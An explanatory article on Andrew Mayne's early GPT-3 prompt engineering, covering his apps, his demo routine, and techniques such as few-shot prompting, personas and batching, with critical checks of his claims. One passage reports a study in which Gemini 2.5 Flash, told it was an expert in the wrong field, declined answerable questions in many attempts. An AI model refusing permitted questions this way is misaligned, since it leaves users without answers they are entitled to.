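# Andrew Mayne's GPT-3 prompt writing and demonstrations, 2020–2022

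## Who was Andrew Mayne in 2020, and how did GPT-3 work?

Andrew Mayne is an American novelist and former stage magician who got early access in 2020 to GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. He experimented with it for hours at a time, wrote blog posts and built small apps to show what it could do, and joined OpenAI that summer. ChatGPT was more than two years away, and few people outside AI research had used a program that could write a coherent page. Much of what Mayne published between 2020 and 2022 is about prompt engineering, which means writing and testing the text given to a model to get a desired behaviour without retraining it.

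### How GPT-3 produced text

GPT-3 takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and adds to it. The added text is called the completion.

GPT-3 processed text as tokens, which are words or parts of words represented by numbers. Its vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. To produce a completion, the software split the prompt into tokens, and the network computed the probability that each token in the vocabulary would come next. The software then picked one, added it to the end and ran the network again on the longer text, repeating this loop without revising earlier tokens.

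A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The network gives each candidate token a score z, and the chance of picking that token is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose three candidates have chances of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the chances become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, so the favourite is more likely to be picked. At 2 they flatten to about 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero the software always takes the top candidate. Mayne later argued against the common view of temperature as a creativity dial, saying that more randomness leads the model to other continuations, some of which are nonsense at high values.

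The original GPT-3 could process at most 2,048 tokens at once, or very roughly 1,500 English words, including both the prompt and the completion. This limit is called the context window. In a June 2022 interview on The Creative Penn (2022), a podcast for authors, Mayne explained how it affected novelists. If GPT-3 writes a long first chapter and then starts on the second, the first is no longer in the window and can't influence the new text unless the user pastes in a summary. OpenAI had recently doubled the limit to about 4,000 tokens, which Mayne estimated at 3,500 words. The usual rule of thumb, three quarters of a word per token, gives about 3,000.

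OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci from smallest to largest. Davinci was the full version, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It was the most capable and got nearly all the attention. Mayne thought the three smaller, faster models deserved more, and he wrote a post arguing for them.

### Why a question could bring more questions

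In 2020 all four were base models, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next piece of text. People who first used language models through ChatGPT can easily forget this.

A person would read the prompt "What is the capital of Peru?" as a request for an answer, but GPT-3 could also complete it with more questions. In the web pages and books that GPT-3 learned from, a line like that often appears in a quiz or worksheet, followed by another question such as "What is the capital of Chile?" The model may well have learned that the answer is Lima, but its training gave it no rule that a question must be followed by an answer.

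In *The Evolution of Prompts*, part of an online guide he published in 2026, Mayne recalls that "Write me a story" might get the reply "No, write it yourself", since a forum thread could run that way. He offers this from memory as an illustration and gives no logged output. The behaviour is easy to reproduce. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives the same plea for advice about overwork to two versions of a small modern model, and the base version just continues the text.

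The remedy was to write the opening of a document that would naturally continue with the wanted text. To get an explanation of quartz, Mayne would type the heading of an imaginary science-journal article on its properties, then "1.", and let the model continue.

Worked examples also made the desired continuation more likely. If a user typed "France: Paris", then "Japan: Tokyo", then "Peru:", the most likely continuation by far was "Lima". A prompt that includes a few solved cases of the task, like this one, is called a few-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt describes or implies the task without solved cases. Neither kind changes the model. The examples affect the output only while they are in the context window, where they use up tokens that the completion might need.

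### The API and its audience

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outsiders on 11 June 2020 through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI (2020) advertised a general "text in, text out" service, whereas most commercial AI systems of the time did one job. Customers could send any text prompt and get back a completion intended to match the prompt's pattern. They could "program" GPT-3 with a few examples, though the company warned that success would vary with the difficulty of the task.

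OpenAI launched the API in a private beta, with the search company Algolia, the study-card company Quizlet and Reddit among the first users, and it reviewed every customer's application before it went live. The company gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model: the sales would help pay for research, the larger models were too expensive for most firms to run, and it could cut off anyone who abused an API but could not recall a published model. Most people in the summer of 2020 therefore saw GPT-3 only in other people's screenshots and demonstrations. Those with access could also use the Playground, a web page where they could type prompts without writing code.

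OpenAI began to offer instruction-tuned models, which have had further training so that they do what a user asks instead of merely continuing the text, as base models do. After more than a year of testing with customers, the company made them the API's default in January 2022. Mayne told The Creative Penn that they were meant to be reliable on the tasks people most often wanted. In *Base Models vs Post-Training*, he remembers the early ones as "very useful for the average person, but very frustrating to me", because he could get base models to do more. In 2020 and 2021, GPT-3 prompts went to a base model by default, so advice on his blog from those years that now looks fussy was often necessary.

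### From magic to OpenAI

Mayne had no background in machine-learning research. He grew up in South Florida, took up magic in high school and went to work on cruise ships. By 2022 he had written more than fifty books on magic. *About Andrew Mayne* lists consulting work for David Copperfield, Penn & Teller and David Blaine, a television series on the A&E network called *Don't Trust Andrew Mayne*, and a programme that used magic tricks to teach critical thinking in public schools. He also wrote thrillers. *Black Fall* earned him a nomination for an Edgar, the American prize for crime fiction, and *The Naturalist* spent six weeks as the top-selling book on Amazon.

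Mayne came to AI through his work on *Andrew Mayne: Ghost Diver*, a Discovery Channel special broadcast in 2019. He planned to swim near great white sharks in a suit meant to hide him from them, and he wanted a camera system that would warn him if one approached from behind. He told The Creative Penn that he began as a complete novice with free image-recognition code and went on to build small neural networks. One of them generated pictures, some of which looked somewhat like a goat.

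OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on 14 February 2019. In *How I Became OpenAI's First Prompt Engineer*, Mayne recalls answering the company's tweet with a joke: "Any advice for a soon-to-be out-of-work novelist?" He then read every sample of GPT-2's writing that OpenAI had put online. He especially remembered a news story about unicorns in the Andes, which was coherent for several hundred words until, as he tells it, the unicorns acquired two horns. He concluded that the model's writing became less consistent with what came before as it grew longer, and he tried to find the point at which this happened.

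He is either misremembering the sample slightly or thinking of another version. In the story OpenAI published with the announcement, the unicorns already have four horns by the second sentence. The general lesson about drift still holds, but he describes this detail as burned into his brain, which is a reason for caution about the rest of what he recalls.

Mayne talked about GPT-2 on podcasts, and he told Big Think he guesses somebody at OpenAI heard him. OpenAI then invited him to try GPT-3 under a non-disclosure agreement. He gives no date for the invitation, but it must have come before the API launched in June, because he says OpenAI featured his app, AI Channels, on launch day. He said in 2022, and has repeated since, that the company thought it was inviting a writer and did not know about the neural networks.

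Mayne says that many other people got the same invitation, and that he stood out because of how much he reported back. He tested how long a prompt could get before the output broke down, and he showed the API team what worked and what only seemed to. Business customers were asking the team what the model was good for, and the team began bringing those questions to him. He considered keeping his best prompts to himself and founding a company, but decided to share them. Some went into OpenAI's library of examples.

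In *Why I Didn't Launch AI Channels*, Mayne says he joined OpenAI in the summer of 2020. In the 2022 interview, he says he started as a contractor, writing documentation and examples, and only later got the title "Creative Applications". The 2026 essay doesn't mention the contract and gives his formal post as Member of Technical Staff (Creative Applications). Both accounts can be true, in which case the contract probably began in the summer of 2020 and the date of the staff job is unknown.

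His next role is better documented. In June 2022 he said that he had moved to OpenAI's communications team the year before as Science Communicator, briefing journalists and explaining the company's research to the public. Brundage and Mayne's *AI Literacy* (2023), an August 2023 talk on OpenAI's forum, also places the move two years earlier. He left after about four years at the company and has hosted its official podcast since 2025.

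### The "first prompt engineer"

Mayne often describes himself as OpenAI's first prompt engineer, and others have repeated the phrase, but the wording varies. He is "the original prompt engineer" in the forum talk and "the first person hired as a prompt engineer" in his 2026 guide. He told Big Think that he was "one of OpenAI's first prompt engineers", adding that it wasn't a very competitive field. The conference FreedomFest billed him as the company's first in 2025 and as "one of the company's first" in 2026. Notes to a July 2025 episode of *The Andrew Mayne Podcast*, his own show, use the word "pioneering" instead.

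All of this comes from Mayne or from publicity of the kind that speakers usually supply themselves. Less comes from OpenAI. The host of the 2023 talk introduced him as a novelist, television performer and science communicator, and Mayne brought up prompt engineering himself. Miles Brundage, a senior colleague who was then head of policy research, was present and did not object, though nobody would expect him to on such an occasion. Logan Kilpatrick, who once ran developer relations at OpenAI, had Mayne on a podcast, and the episode notes, Kilpatrick and Fortman's *Andrew Mayne*, likewise describe him as a magician turned science communicator. The closest thing to official support is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which credits him among the people who worked on "novel capability discovery". That credit fits his account of his work well, but it isn't evidence that he was the first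 to do it.

"First prompt engineer" can mean several things. Mayne may have been the first person OpenAI took on mainly to work out prompts, which is plausible given how early he arrived, but so far this rests on his word. The researchers who built GPT-3 wrote prompts before he did, to measure what it could do, and his formal title was something else. Mayne himself is modest, writing that colleagues called him "the prompt whisperer" probably because nobody else had the time to sit and experiment.

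### What survives from 2020–2022

The best evidence is Mayne's blog, which has an archive of 35 posts, about half of them on GPT-3 or its API. The archive page gives no dates, so the order of the posts is easier to establish than their timing, though their wording helps a little. In an early post on summarization, he separates his own experiments from "the examples OpenAI provided", and in later ones he writes of "our OpenAI documentation" and of features that "we recently added". So from some point in 2020, OpenAI was paying Mayne to make GPT-3 look useful while he wrote the blog.

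The essayist Gwern also hosts a copy of the summarization post as it stood on Mayne's original WordPress blog, *OpenAI API Alchemy*, with its prompts and completions, so readers can check at least one demonstration against the text of the time. Gwern's long page on GPT-3 cites several of Mayne's posts, which shows that at least one serious outside user was reading them. The June 2022 interview is the strongest evidence among the interviews because Mayne was still on the staff and the events were only two years old.

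The 2026 guide covers far more, with more than sixty entries, but it needs the most careful reading. Mayne warns in its introduction that some of the techniques are for models nobody uses any more. He also explains that he made the guide with an app, coded with OpenAI's Codex, that collects his notes and formats them into posts, so it is hard to tell how much of the phrasing is his. Where the guide and a post from 2020 disagree about the wording of a prompt or GPT-3's response, the post is more reliable.

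## What did his demonstrations show that GPT-3 could do?

Before joining OpenAI, Mayne built two apps on GPT-3: AI Channels, a collection of bots for different tasks, and AI|Writer, which answered email in the voice of famous people. He also wrote a blog series titled "OpenAI API Alchemy", and at OpenAI he put together a routine of short demos for visitors. Most of what he wanted to show holds up. GPT-3 could match a voice, format or reading level from a few lines of prompt. It was much weaker on facts, and some of the samples he chose to publish contain errors he doesn't mention.

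### AI Channels

AI Channels had separate conversation channels for games, web search, work and plain chat. Mayne recalls that a small, cheap step first worked out what the user wanted, and the app then switched to a prompt suited to that request. The app could save facts from a conversation. It could also fetch outside text and paste it into the prompt, a method engineers now call retrieval-augmented generation. Mayne writes that the term didn't exist yet. The paper that introduced it came out in May 2020, a few weeks before the API, but he may well have built his version first, since he wrote on the API's launch day that OpenAI had given him access "a few months ago".

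He never released the app, and gives cost and speed as the main reasons. GPT-3 cost about six cents per 1,000 tokens, including both prompt and completion. Summarising an 800-word article therefore cost five or six cents, which he thought a news organisation could afford. Conversation cost more because an app had to resend the earlier turns with each new message. A call that filled the 2,048-token window cost about 12 cents, so someone who made 70 such calls a day would have cost about $60 a week. Mayne modelled subscriptions, free tiers and advertising in a spreadsheet and disliked all of them. The replies were also slow enough to make a user impatient.

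His other reasons were that he knew almost no programmers, that he didn't want to build chatbots as company for lonely people, though he saw a market for them, and that OpenAI was offering him a job. He maintains that the model's intelligence was never the obstacle, but he made that judgement years later, about a product that never had to satisfy paying users.

### AI|Writer

AI|Writer users addressed an email to a figure such as Marie Curie or the Incredible Hulk and received a reply in character. According to Mayne's web page for the project, *AI|Writer*, the app worked out what the message was asking and whom it was for, then had GPT-3 answer as that person from its "internal knowledge" of them. Letters suit a base model well because the natural way to continue a question to Stephen Hawking and the opening of his reply is to finish the reply.

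Messages could be up to about 300 words long. The characters had no memory of earlier letters, and the app deleted each email after answering it. Mayne warned users that the replies were not a reliable source and did not reflect anyone's real opinions, and he asked anyone sharing them to say that an AI had written them. The Next Web's *New AI project captures Jane Austen’s thoughts on social media* (6 July 2020) repeated the first warning.

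Mayne asked several simulated characters who invented calculus. Historians credit Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz with inventing it independently. The simulated Newton nearly always claimed sole credit and was curt about it, much like the real Newton, who spent years accusing Leibniz of theft. The simulated Leibniz sometimes claimed the invention and sometimes gave a vague answer, though the real Leibniz was clear on the point. In one letter, the simulated Leibniz threatened to kill Mayne for saying someone else had invented it. His answers varied because the app started each letter afresh and chose tokens randomly, so it could produce any plausible reply. Mayne told users to expect inconsistent answers.

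He also wrote on the page that characters "do well with historical facts". The letter from Hawking, one of his selected examples, is a poor advertisement for their science. Mayne had asked for an explanation of Hawking radiation that he could give to his blog's readers. The physics is roughly this: quantum effects near a black hole's horizon make it give off heat radiation, at a temperature

T = ħc³ / (8πGMk),

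where M is the black hole's mass and the other letters are constants. Radiating costs the black hole energy, so it loses mass and shrinks, and as M falls it gets hotter.

The simulated letter says that a black hole must radiate to avoid shrinking, which is backwards. The Bekenstein–Hawking formula gives a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to the area of its horizon, and is one of the best-known results in the field, but the letter presents it as a way to extract energy that few physicists know. The letter also equates the formula with the second law of thermodynamics, when it actually lets physicists extend that law to black holes. The simulated Hawking refers Mayne to a book by Preskill for the exact calculation, though Hawking published the result himself in papers of 1974 and 1975. John Preskill is a real physicist who once won a bet with Hawking about black holes, which probably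 made his name a likely next word.

The vocabulary is right (horizon area, black-body radiation, thermodynamics), but the explanation is missing, and a reader who needed it could not have noticed.

Some of the other letters on the page are better. When Mayne asked Alan Turing about a computer that could write as a famous person, GPT-3 replied with a dry remark about how many decent, rational people such a computer might fool. Ada Lovelace's letter is muddled. It opens with a complaint that people now say "Leonardo" instead of "Leonardo", and never addresses the 21st-century computers Mayne had asked about.

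Mayne later took AI|Writer down. He told The Creative Penn in 2022 that OpenAI's guidelines had become more protective. A user could have written to Pol Pot, he said. By then the company would have wanted someone to check such replies before they were sent.

### Quantum computing for a second grader

The summarization post has the best-documented demo of the period. The prompt began "My second grader asked me what this passage means:", followed by three quotation marks. Mayne then pasted in the first five paragraphs of Wikipedia's article on quantum computing, about 600 words, and closed the quotation. He ended the prompt with the line "I rephrased it for him, in plain language a second grader can understand:" and another set of quotation marks for the model to continue from.

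Mayne took the example from OpenAI's Playground, and in *The Fifth-Grade Summary Moment*, part of his 2026 guide, he writes that he doesn't know who invented it. He remembers it there as a direct instruction, "Summarize this for a fifth-grader". The 2020 version is a short story told by a parent, which was safer with a base model that might not follow a direct instruction. The sentence before the gap introduces the paraphrase that the model has to fill in. The open quotation marks show where the paraphrase starts, and closing them gives the model a natural place to stop. Mayne's imaginary journal article on quartz uses the same method, which Gwern illustrates with the second-grader prompt.

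GPT-3's version for the second grader is a single 64-word sentence. In it, a hundred people working on a problem for a hundred years could not solve it with a regular computer, but they could solve it in the same time with "a special kind of computer called a Quantum Computer".

That hardly explains quantum computing. It conveys that quantum computers can do something ordinary ones can't, but it would fit any powerful machine if the name were changed. It doesn't describe how they work, even in a child's terms. Read literally, it doesn't even say the quantum computer is faster, since both teams get a century. Arguably, a seven-year-old needs only the gist, and "a special computer for very hard problems" is a decent one, but a child that age would also struggle with a 64-word sentence.

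Mayne then changed "second grader" to "eighth grader" in the opening line. The new output has actual content: quantum computing uses a superposition of 1 and 0, quantum logic gates connect pairs of qubits, and the result is faster computation. But it wrongly describes ordinary computers as calculating "one bit at a time", when they handle 64 bits in a single step and often run many steps in parallel. Its claim about speed is too broad, because quantum computers are faster only for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, where the right answers reinforce each other and the wrong ones cancel out. The summary omits this interference, which is central to how they gain their speed.

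The two outputs show that a small change to the prompt could shift GPT-3's vocabulary and level of detail toward the intended audience. Mayne claimed more in the post, writing that this was "honest to goodness getting what the text is saying". His evidence was one output for each grade, and he didn't say how many he had tried. Gwern, who was generating poems with GPT-3 in the same months, estimated that one completion in three to five was worth showing.

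In the 2026 essay, Mayne makes a better argument for the demo's importance. Many older summarizers were extractive, meaning that they copied the most representative sentence from a document, while GPT-3 wrote new sentences. The hundred people and the hundred years support his point, since they don't read like an encyclopedia. They also show the risk of writing new sentences, because a program that only copies sentences can't add a false one. This risk matters for the uses Mayne proposed in 2020, which included a textbook that adjusts to the reader and simplified instructions from doctors and directions on medicines, where a slip like "one bit at a time" could hurt someone.

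He also recalls building a summarizer for an organisation and judging its output at least as good as the human-written samples. The client disagreed, could explain only that it was "just the way it feels", and turned down a blind test. Mayne concluded that the objection was social. He may be right, but without the test his rating is no better supported than the client's.

### Emails, emoji, scripts and code

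The other "Alchemy" posts apply the same pattern completion to different material. Mayne's email demo used a few-shot prompt that paired short instructions with finished messages. *Early Sentence-to-Email Prompts* includes a version from 2020, with its original typing errors. In one pair, "Invite Amanda and Paul to my party on Friday night" becomes an email that promises singing, drinking and dancing, which the instruction doesn't mention. Examples like this taught the model to make up suitable details. Mayne thinks he may have been the first to write such a prompt. He now doubts that it made the world better, because people use one model to expand a sentence into an email and another to shorten it again.

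For the emoji post, Mayne had GPT-3 retell films in emoji. Gwern preserves two of the results, 🤖🤐 for *The Matrix* and 🏹🥊🌽🏆 for *The Hunger Games*. They are easy to follow if you already know the title, and asking people to guess the title from the emoji would have been a harder test. A feature in the game AI Dungeon was later based on this demo.

Another small app turned a script into prose fiction and back. Dynamically Typed's *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm*, a newsletter from July 2020, singled it out as particularly impressive because the story included relevant details that weren't in the script. A novelist may want such additions, but they caused the problem in the Hawking letter.

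Mayne also wrote about code and formatting. Gwern credits him with getting GPT-3 to rewrite HTML, the markup behind web pages, and to put legal language into plain English. The index to the 2026 guide adds regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text), which Mayne had GPT-3 write from descriptions in ordinary English. An advantage of code is that users can test it by running it. Gwern also cites Mayne's demonstration of the API's search function, which could find a film from an abstract description of its plot, while a keyword search would need matching words.

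In a more quantitative post from the period, Mayne reported that GPT-3 could recall details from a 1,500-word article in its prompt, repeat passages of it word for word, and reproduce more than 250 items from a list.

### The routine for visitors

At OpenAI, Mayne had to explain GPT-3 to reporters, politicians, developers and board members. In *GPT Demo Set List*, he prints the thirteen prompts he used, which he found in old documents, and adds later notes on what each was for. They are numbered 1 to 14, with 7 missing. The prompts do look old, since the passage about Jupiter gives the planet 79 known moons, the correct figure in 2020.

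Mayne began with how the model works, showing the beginning of the Gettysburg Address as 34 token numbers, with 11 for every comma. He wanted people to understand that GPT-3 receives numbers rather than letters, which explains some of its odder mistakes. Then he typed "A long time ago". At a low temperature, the model tended to continue with something like the opening of *Star Wars*, and at a higher one it produced other continuations.

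Several items were meant to show practical uses. An unfinished list of astronomical discoveries and a table of films, with columns separated by vertical bars, showed that GPT-3 would keep to a format. In a comprehension exercise, it had to infer people's motives from a short text. The second-grader prompt, which Mayne calls one of his favourite "wow" demos, used the Jupiter passage. In the last item, a customer complains about a game called *World War Mice*, and the model has to answer five questions, including what the product was and whether the customer was polite. This was the pitch to businesses, which had large amounts of unstructured text and wanted structured data.

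In a third group of demonstrations, GPT-3 spoke in character. Mayne had it explain action at a distance as Richard Feynman, and he asked its Benjamin Franklin and Ada Lovelace about their inventions. The group also included two chatbots: Musicbot, which declined any question that wasn't about music, and the sarcastic Marv, which was meant to be both funny and correct. Separately, Mayne used a translation demo to show an ability that nobody had deliberately trained into the model, though GPT-3's training text included plenty of French, some of it alongside English.

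Many visitors assumed that GPT-3 was a database with a conversational interface. Mayne usually responded by having it write an essay comparing the television series *Stranger Things* with Stephen King's *It*. He reasoned that a database can only return what somebody has put into it, so it could not have produced an original essay.

The conclusion is right, but this essay is weak evidence for it. *Stranger Things* began in 2016 and critics compared it with *It* almost at once, so the web had many such comparisons by the time OpenAI gathered GPT-3's training text. The model could have repeated one of them or combined several. To rule that out, Mayne would have had to search the web for matching passages or choose two works that nobody had compared.

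His own list contains a better test of the theory that GPT-3 worked like a database. Mayne made up *World War Mice*, so no stored document held the answers to his five questions, and the model had to get them from the letter in the prompt. The *Star Wars* opening shows that GPT-3 did sometimes reproduce text it had learned, but its output didn't show whether it was recalling text or recombining it. GPT-3 was also less reliable than a database, which will return the correct account of Hawking radiation if it holds one, whereas GPT-3 could get it wrong.

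Mayne later noticed that his routine of thirteen prompts resembled a set list from his first career as a magician, with tricks in a fixed order, each meant to get a certain response. The comparison may reveal more than he intended, because magicians drop tricks that fail. Gwern held that a good completion proves an ability is there, while a bad one may only mean that the prompt was bad. By that standard, the routine was sound evidence of what GPT-3 could do at its best. But because Mayne knew the prompts would work, they couldn't show how often GPT-3 failed, which anyone deciding whether to build a business on it also needed to know.

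He adds that GPT-OSS 20B, an open model small enough to run on a MacBook, can now do everything on the list. It has about 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as GPT-3.

### What he told writers

Mayne's fellow novelists mostly wanted to know whether a machine would replace them. In a post called "Will artificial intelligence ever write a novel?", he said he believed it would. He still thought so in June 2022, when he told The Creative Penn that a model able to read a million biographies would know human experience more deeply than any of us. But he didn't think GPT-3 could write a novel, because its context window was too short.

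His example was Harry Potter, who grows up believing that his parents died in a car crash. A program that summarizes the book piece by piece may report the crash as fact and miss the correction. Mayne places the correction at the end of the book, but Hagrid tells Harry the truth in the fourth chapter. This hardly affects the argument, since four chapters were already too long for the context window.

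In the meantime he recommended GPT-3 as an "amplifier", a word he still uses in his 2026 guide. A writer could give it a thin character description and ask for a richer one, or type "in conclusion" after some paragraphs of non-fiction and see how the model summed up their point. Watching it condense text had led him to begin his own non-fiction pieces with a one-line summary. He told listeners to brief the model as an editor would brief a freelancer, naming the publication and the topic. He also thought authors were overlooking two recent additions to the API, one that inserted text between two existing passages and one that could rewrite a passage in the first person.

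Mayne was on OpenAI's communications staff by then, so reassuring writers was nearly part of his job. Still, he conceded that making any one thing would take fewer people. He was optimistic because readers care who wrote a book and somebody still has to make the choices that writing consists of. He compared novelists to a portrait painter seeing a photograph in 1826, who might well have been frightened and could not have imagined James Cameron's career. This is a fair point about art as a whole, but it offers little reassurance to the portrait painter.

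Mayne was stricter about disclosure than many authors at the time. He said writers should probably tell their audience if an AI had done most of the work, though he admitted that it was already unclear what counted as "assisted by AI" when Google Docs could finish your sentences. He believed he was probably the first to publish GPT-3's writing in a book, in a passage of dialogue spoken by a computer character.

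## Which prompt techniques did he teach, and why did they work?

Mayne began his post "How to get better Q&A answers from GPT-3" by describing the model as unusually good at imitation, and nearly all of his advice follows from that. Mayne explained that if the first line of a prompt could come from a romance novel, the model tends to continue in that style. That is why his prompts, like the one on quartz, look like the beginnings of documents.

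The programmer Andrew Cantino gave similar advice in *Prompt Engineering Tips and Tricks with GPT-3* (2021). He pointed out that documents rarely change style halfway through, so a prompt with spelling mistakes tends to get a completion that has them too.

Mayne rarely gave success rates, so the better evidence on those comes from other people's tests.

### Prompts without examples

In the tests in OpenAI's 2020 paper "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", GPT-3 usually did better with more examples. Mayne argued in his post on the zero-shot approach that many tasks need no examples, and that several prompts in OpenAI's own documentation had none. One zero-shot prompt from his demo routine is "Q: How far away is the moon?" with "A:" on the next line. GPT-3 might continue a bare question with more questions, but in text with this layout an answer nearly always follows the "A:".

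Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested the idea on translation from French to English. They used two of the smaller GPT-3 models and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Their "simple colon" prompt was only this:

```
French: [sentence to translate]
English:
```

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
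|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful French translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples easily beat OpenAI's format with ten, and adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score by only 0.1. The result is less clear on Babbage, where OpenAI's format with ten examples beat the colon prompt with none. OpenAI had also reported scores of 36.4 and 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than any in the table, but API limits prevented Reynolds and McDonell from repeating that test. Better wording could therefore replace ten examples on one model, but nobody had shown that it could replace 64.

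Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples often show GPT-3 which task to do rather than teach it the task. Ten sentence pairs are too few to teach anyone French. With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the model often didn't attempt a translation and instead wrote another French sentence or a row of blanks. A single example could make the translation worse, because the model sometimes treated it as the start of a story and carried its content into the next translation.

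Mayne's advice is still good, partly because instruction-tuned models respond to a plain request. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), worked examples mostly helped strong recent models format their answers, and rarely did better than a prompt without any. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test of reasoning about worlds with altered rules, examples consistently lowered scores, and the researchers weren't sure why. But in *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), sixteen examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of image questions from 52.17% to 73.52%, though examples made Qwen2.5-VL-32B notably worse. It makes sense to start without examples and add them if the output is wrong.

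### Marv and the use of examples

Examples are more useful when the writer wants a manner that is hard to describe. Mayne's prompt for a sarcastic chatbot contains a one-line description, "Marv is a chatbot that reluctantly answers questions", and four short exchanges separated by lines of three hash marks. When a user asks how many pounds are in a kilogram, Marv replies "This again?", gives the answer as 2.2 and tells the user to make a note of it. When asked what HTML means, he first asks whether Google was too busy.

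Mayne thought it was harder to make GPT-3 both funny and correct than just funny. The first three answers each contain a complaint or joke and a correct fact, so an answer with both is the most likely continuation. If he had shown only jokes, a joke without a correct fact would have fitted just as well. The hash marks separate the exchanges into distinct cases, which should reduce the kind of carry-over that Reynolds and McDonell saw. They also signal the software to stop generating text.

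The fourth answer defines a stealth jet as "a jet that's stealthy". Mayne says GPT-3 wrote that line, and he still finds it funny. It is the only uninformative answer of the four. The examples made a factual answer more likely, but GPT-3 could still match the pattern with a statement that was true by definition. The examples also couldn't supply a fact that GPT-3 hadn't learned.

Mayne still recommends separators, now mainly to keep instructions apart from the text that the model should work on.

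He also used characters to get better answers. In *Invoking Experts in Prompts*, he recalls a prompt from the summer of 2020 that began "My machine learning professor told me how to build a classifier". The classifier had to tell whether people were saying that something had worked, even if they swore. Mayne remembers "significantly better output" but gives no comparison. The idea was reasonable for a base model, because its training text included work by both experts and beginners, and mentioning an expert should make expert writing more likely. The "masterful French translator" prompt in the table, a small test of this idea, scored three points higher than the colon prompt on Babbage and slightly lower on Curie.

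Telling a current model that it is an expert does little for its factual accuracy. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models 498 difficult questions, 25 times each, under a range of personas. Expert personas didn't reliably help, although Gemini 2.0 Flash improved modestly on one of the two question sets. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told it was an expert in the wrong field, it declined to answer in more than ten of the 25 attempts, on average. Search Engine Journal reported on a later study in which accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short persona and 66.3% with a long one, though personas improved writing and safety. Basil and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their result doesn't show that Mayne was wrong about GPT-3 in 2020. A persona can still change the tone of an answer, which was Marv's main purpose.

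### Batching, or "20x more efficient"

OpenAI charged for every token in the prompt on every call, so a developer who sorted a thousand reviews one at a time paid for the same examples a thousand times. In "Advanced Prompt Design for GPT-3: How to make a prompt 20x more efficient", Mayne advised showing the model the task and then how to do it for a whole list of inputs. A prompt of this kind might read:

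```
Reviews:
1. The battery died in a day.
2. Best headphones I have owned.
Labels:
1. negative
2. positive

Reviews:
1. Arrived broken.
2. My daughter loves it.
3. Would buy again.
Labels:
1.
```

If the instructions and examples take 200 tokens and each item with its label takes 15, twenty separate calls use 20 × (200 + 15) = 4,300 tokens, while one call for all twenty items uses 200 + (20 × 15) = 500. At Davinci's price of six cents per 1,000 tokens, the cost falls from about 26 cents to 3 cents.

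This reduces the number of calls by a factor of twenty and the number of tokens by a factor of 8.6. A longer list would reduce token use further, but with these figures the reduction can never exceed a factor of about 14, because each item still needs its own 15 tokens.

Mayne's summary of the post doesn't define "20x". The best clue is in his 2026 guide, where *Prompt Size Reduction Checklist* describes his work for a client who was sorting payments into categories. Mayne merged some labels, removed repeated examples (including, by his account, six copies of the same Spotify bill), and had the model classify several payments per call. The prompt became half as long and returned five times as many results, which he called a "10x return on each API call". So "20x" probably measured either results per call or, as in this example, results per dollar, rather than accuracy.

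A batch also had to fit in the context window, so Mayne's tests with a 1,500-word article and a list of more than 250 items give some idea of how large a batch could be. He described the tests as measuring short-term memory, though the model only had to copy text that was still in the prompt. The article would take up about 2,000 of the 2,048 tokens, leaving room to repeat only a sentence or two. For 250 items to appear twice in the window, each could take only about four tokens, or a couple of words. Labelling an item is also harder than copying it, so a model that can repeat 250 items may not be able to classify them all. Context windows are now far larger, which makes the limit on length much less important.

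Cheng, Kasai and Yu formally tested the method on ten datasets in *Batch Prompting* (2023). Putting six items in each batch cut the cost of using OpenAI's Codex model up to fivefold, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

Larger batches are riskier on some models. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) describes tests of three Qwen3 models with batches of up to 64. Accuracy held up reasonably well with fewer than 16 news stories or fewer than eight maths problems, but fell sharply as batches grew. The batch of twenty in the calculation above would be too large for either task. By contrast, batches of fifteen in *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) raised the average accuracy of two reasoning models from 75.0% to 78.2% and cut the tokens used for reasoning from 2,950 to 710.

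Developers still learn the technique from courses such as *Bulk prompts*. Those who only want a lower price can instead submit separate prompts in bulk to OpenAI, which since April 2024 has charged half price for such requests if the customer can wait up to 24 hours, as Simon Willison described in *OpenAI Batch API* (2024).

### Musicbot and the middle layer

A chatbot for one subject has to recognise questions on other subjects. Mayne's post *A simple method to keep GPT-3 focused in a conversation* gives two versions of a bot that should discuss only music. The first has a one-line description and three questions about who wrote a song, each with an answer. One answer wrongly credits "I'm a Believer" to the Monkees, who recorded it, instead of Neil Diamond, who wrote it. Mayne writes that if a user asks for a good movie, Musicbot quickly becomes a Moviebot. He also worried that the word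 "music" might be enough to get a helpful reply to "Would you help me rob a music store?"

In the second version, Mayne added the line "Is this a music question:" between each question and its reply, and filled in "Yes" or "No". He also added the question "Was Frank Sinatra an astronaut?", which is about a singer but not about music. He labeled it "No" and had Musicbot reply that it can only answer questions about music. The prompt ends with a new question and an unfinished label for GPT-3 to complete. Mayne called the added labeling step a "middle layer".

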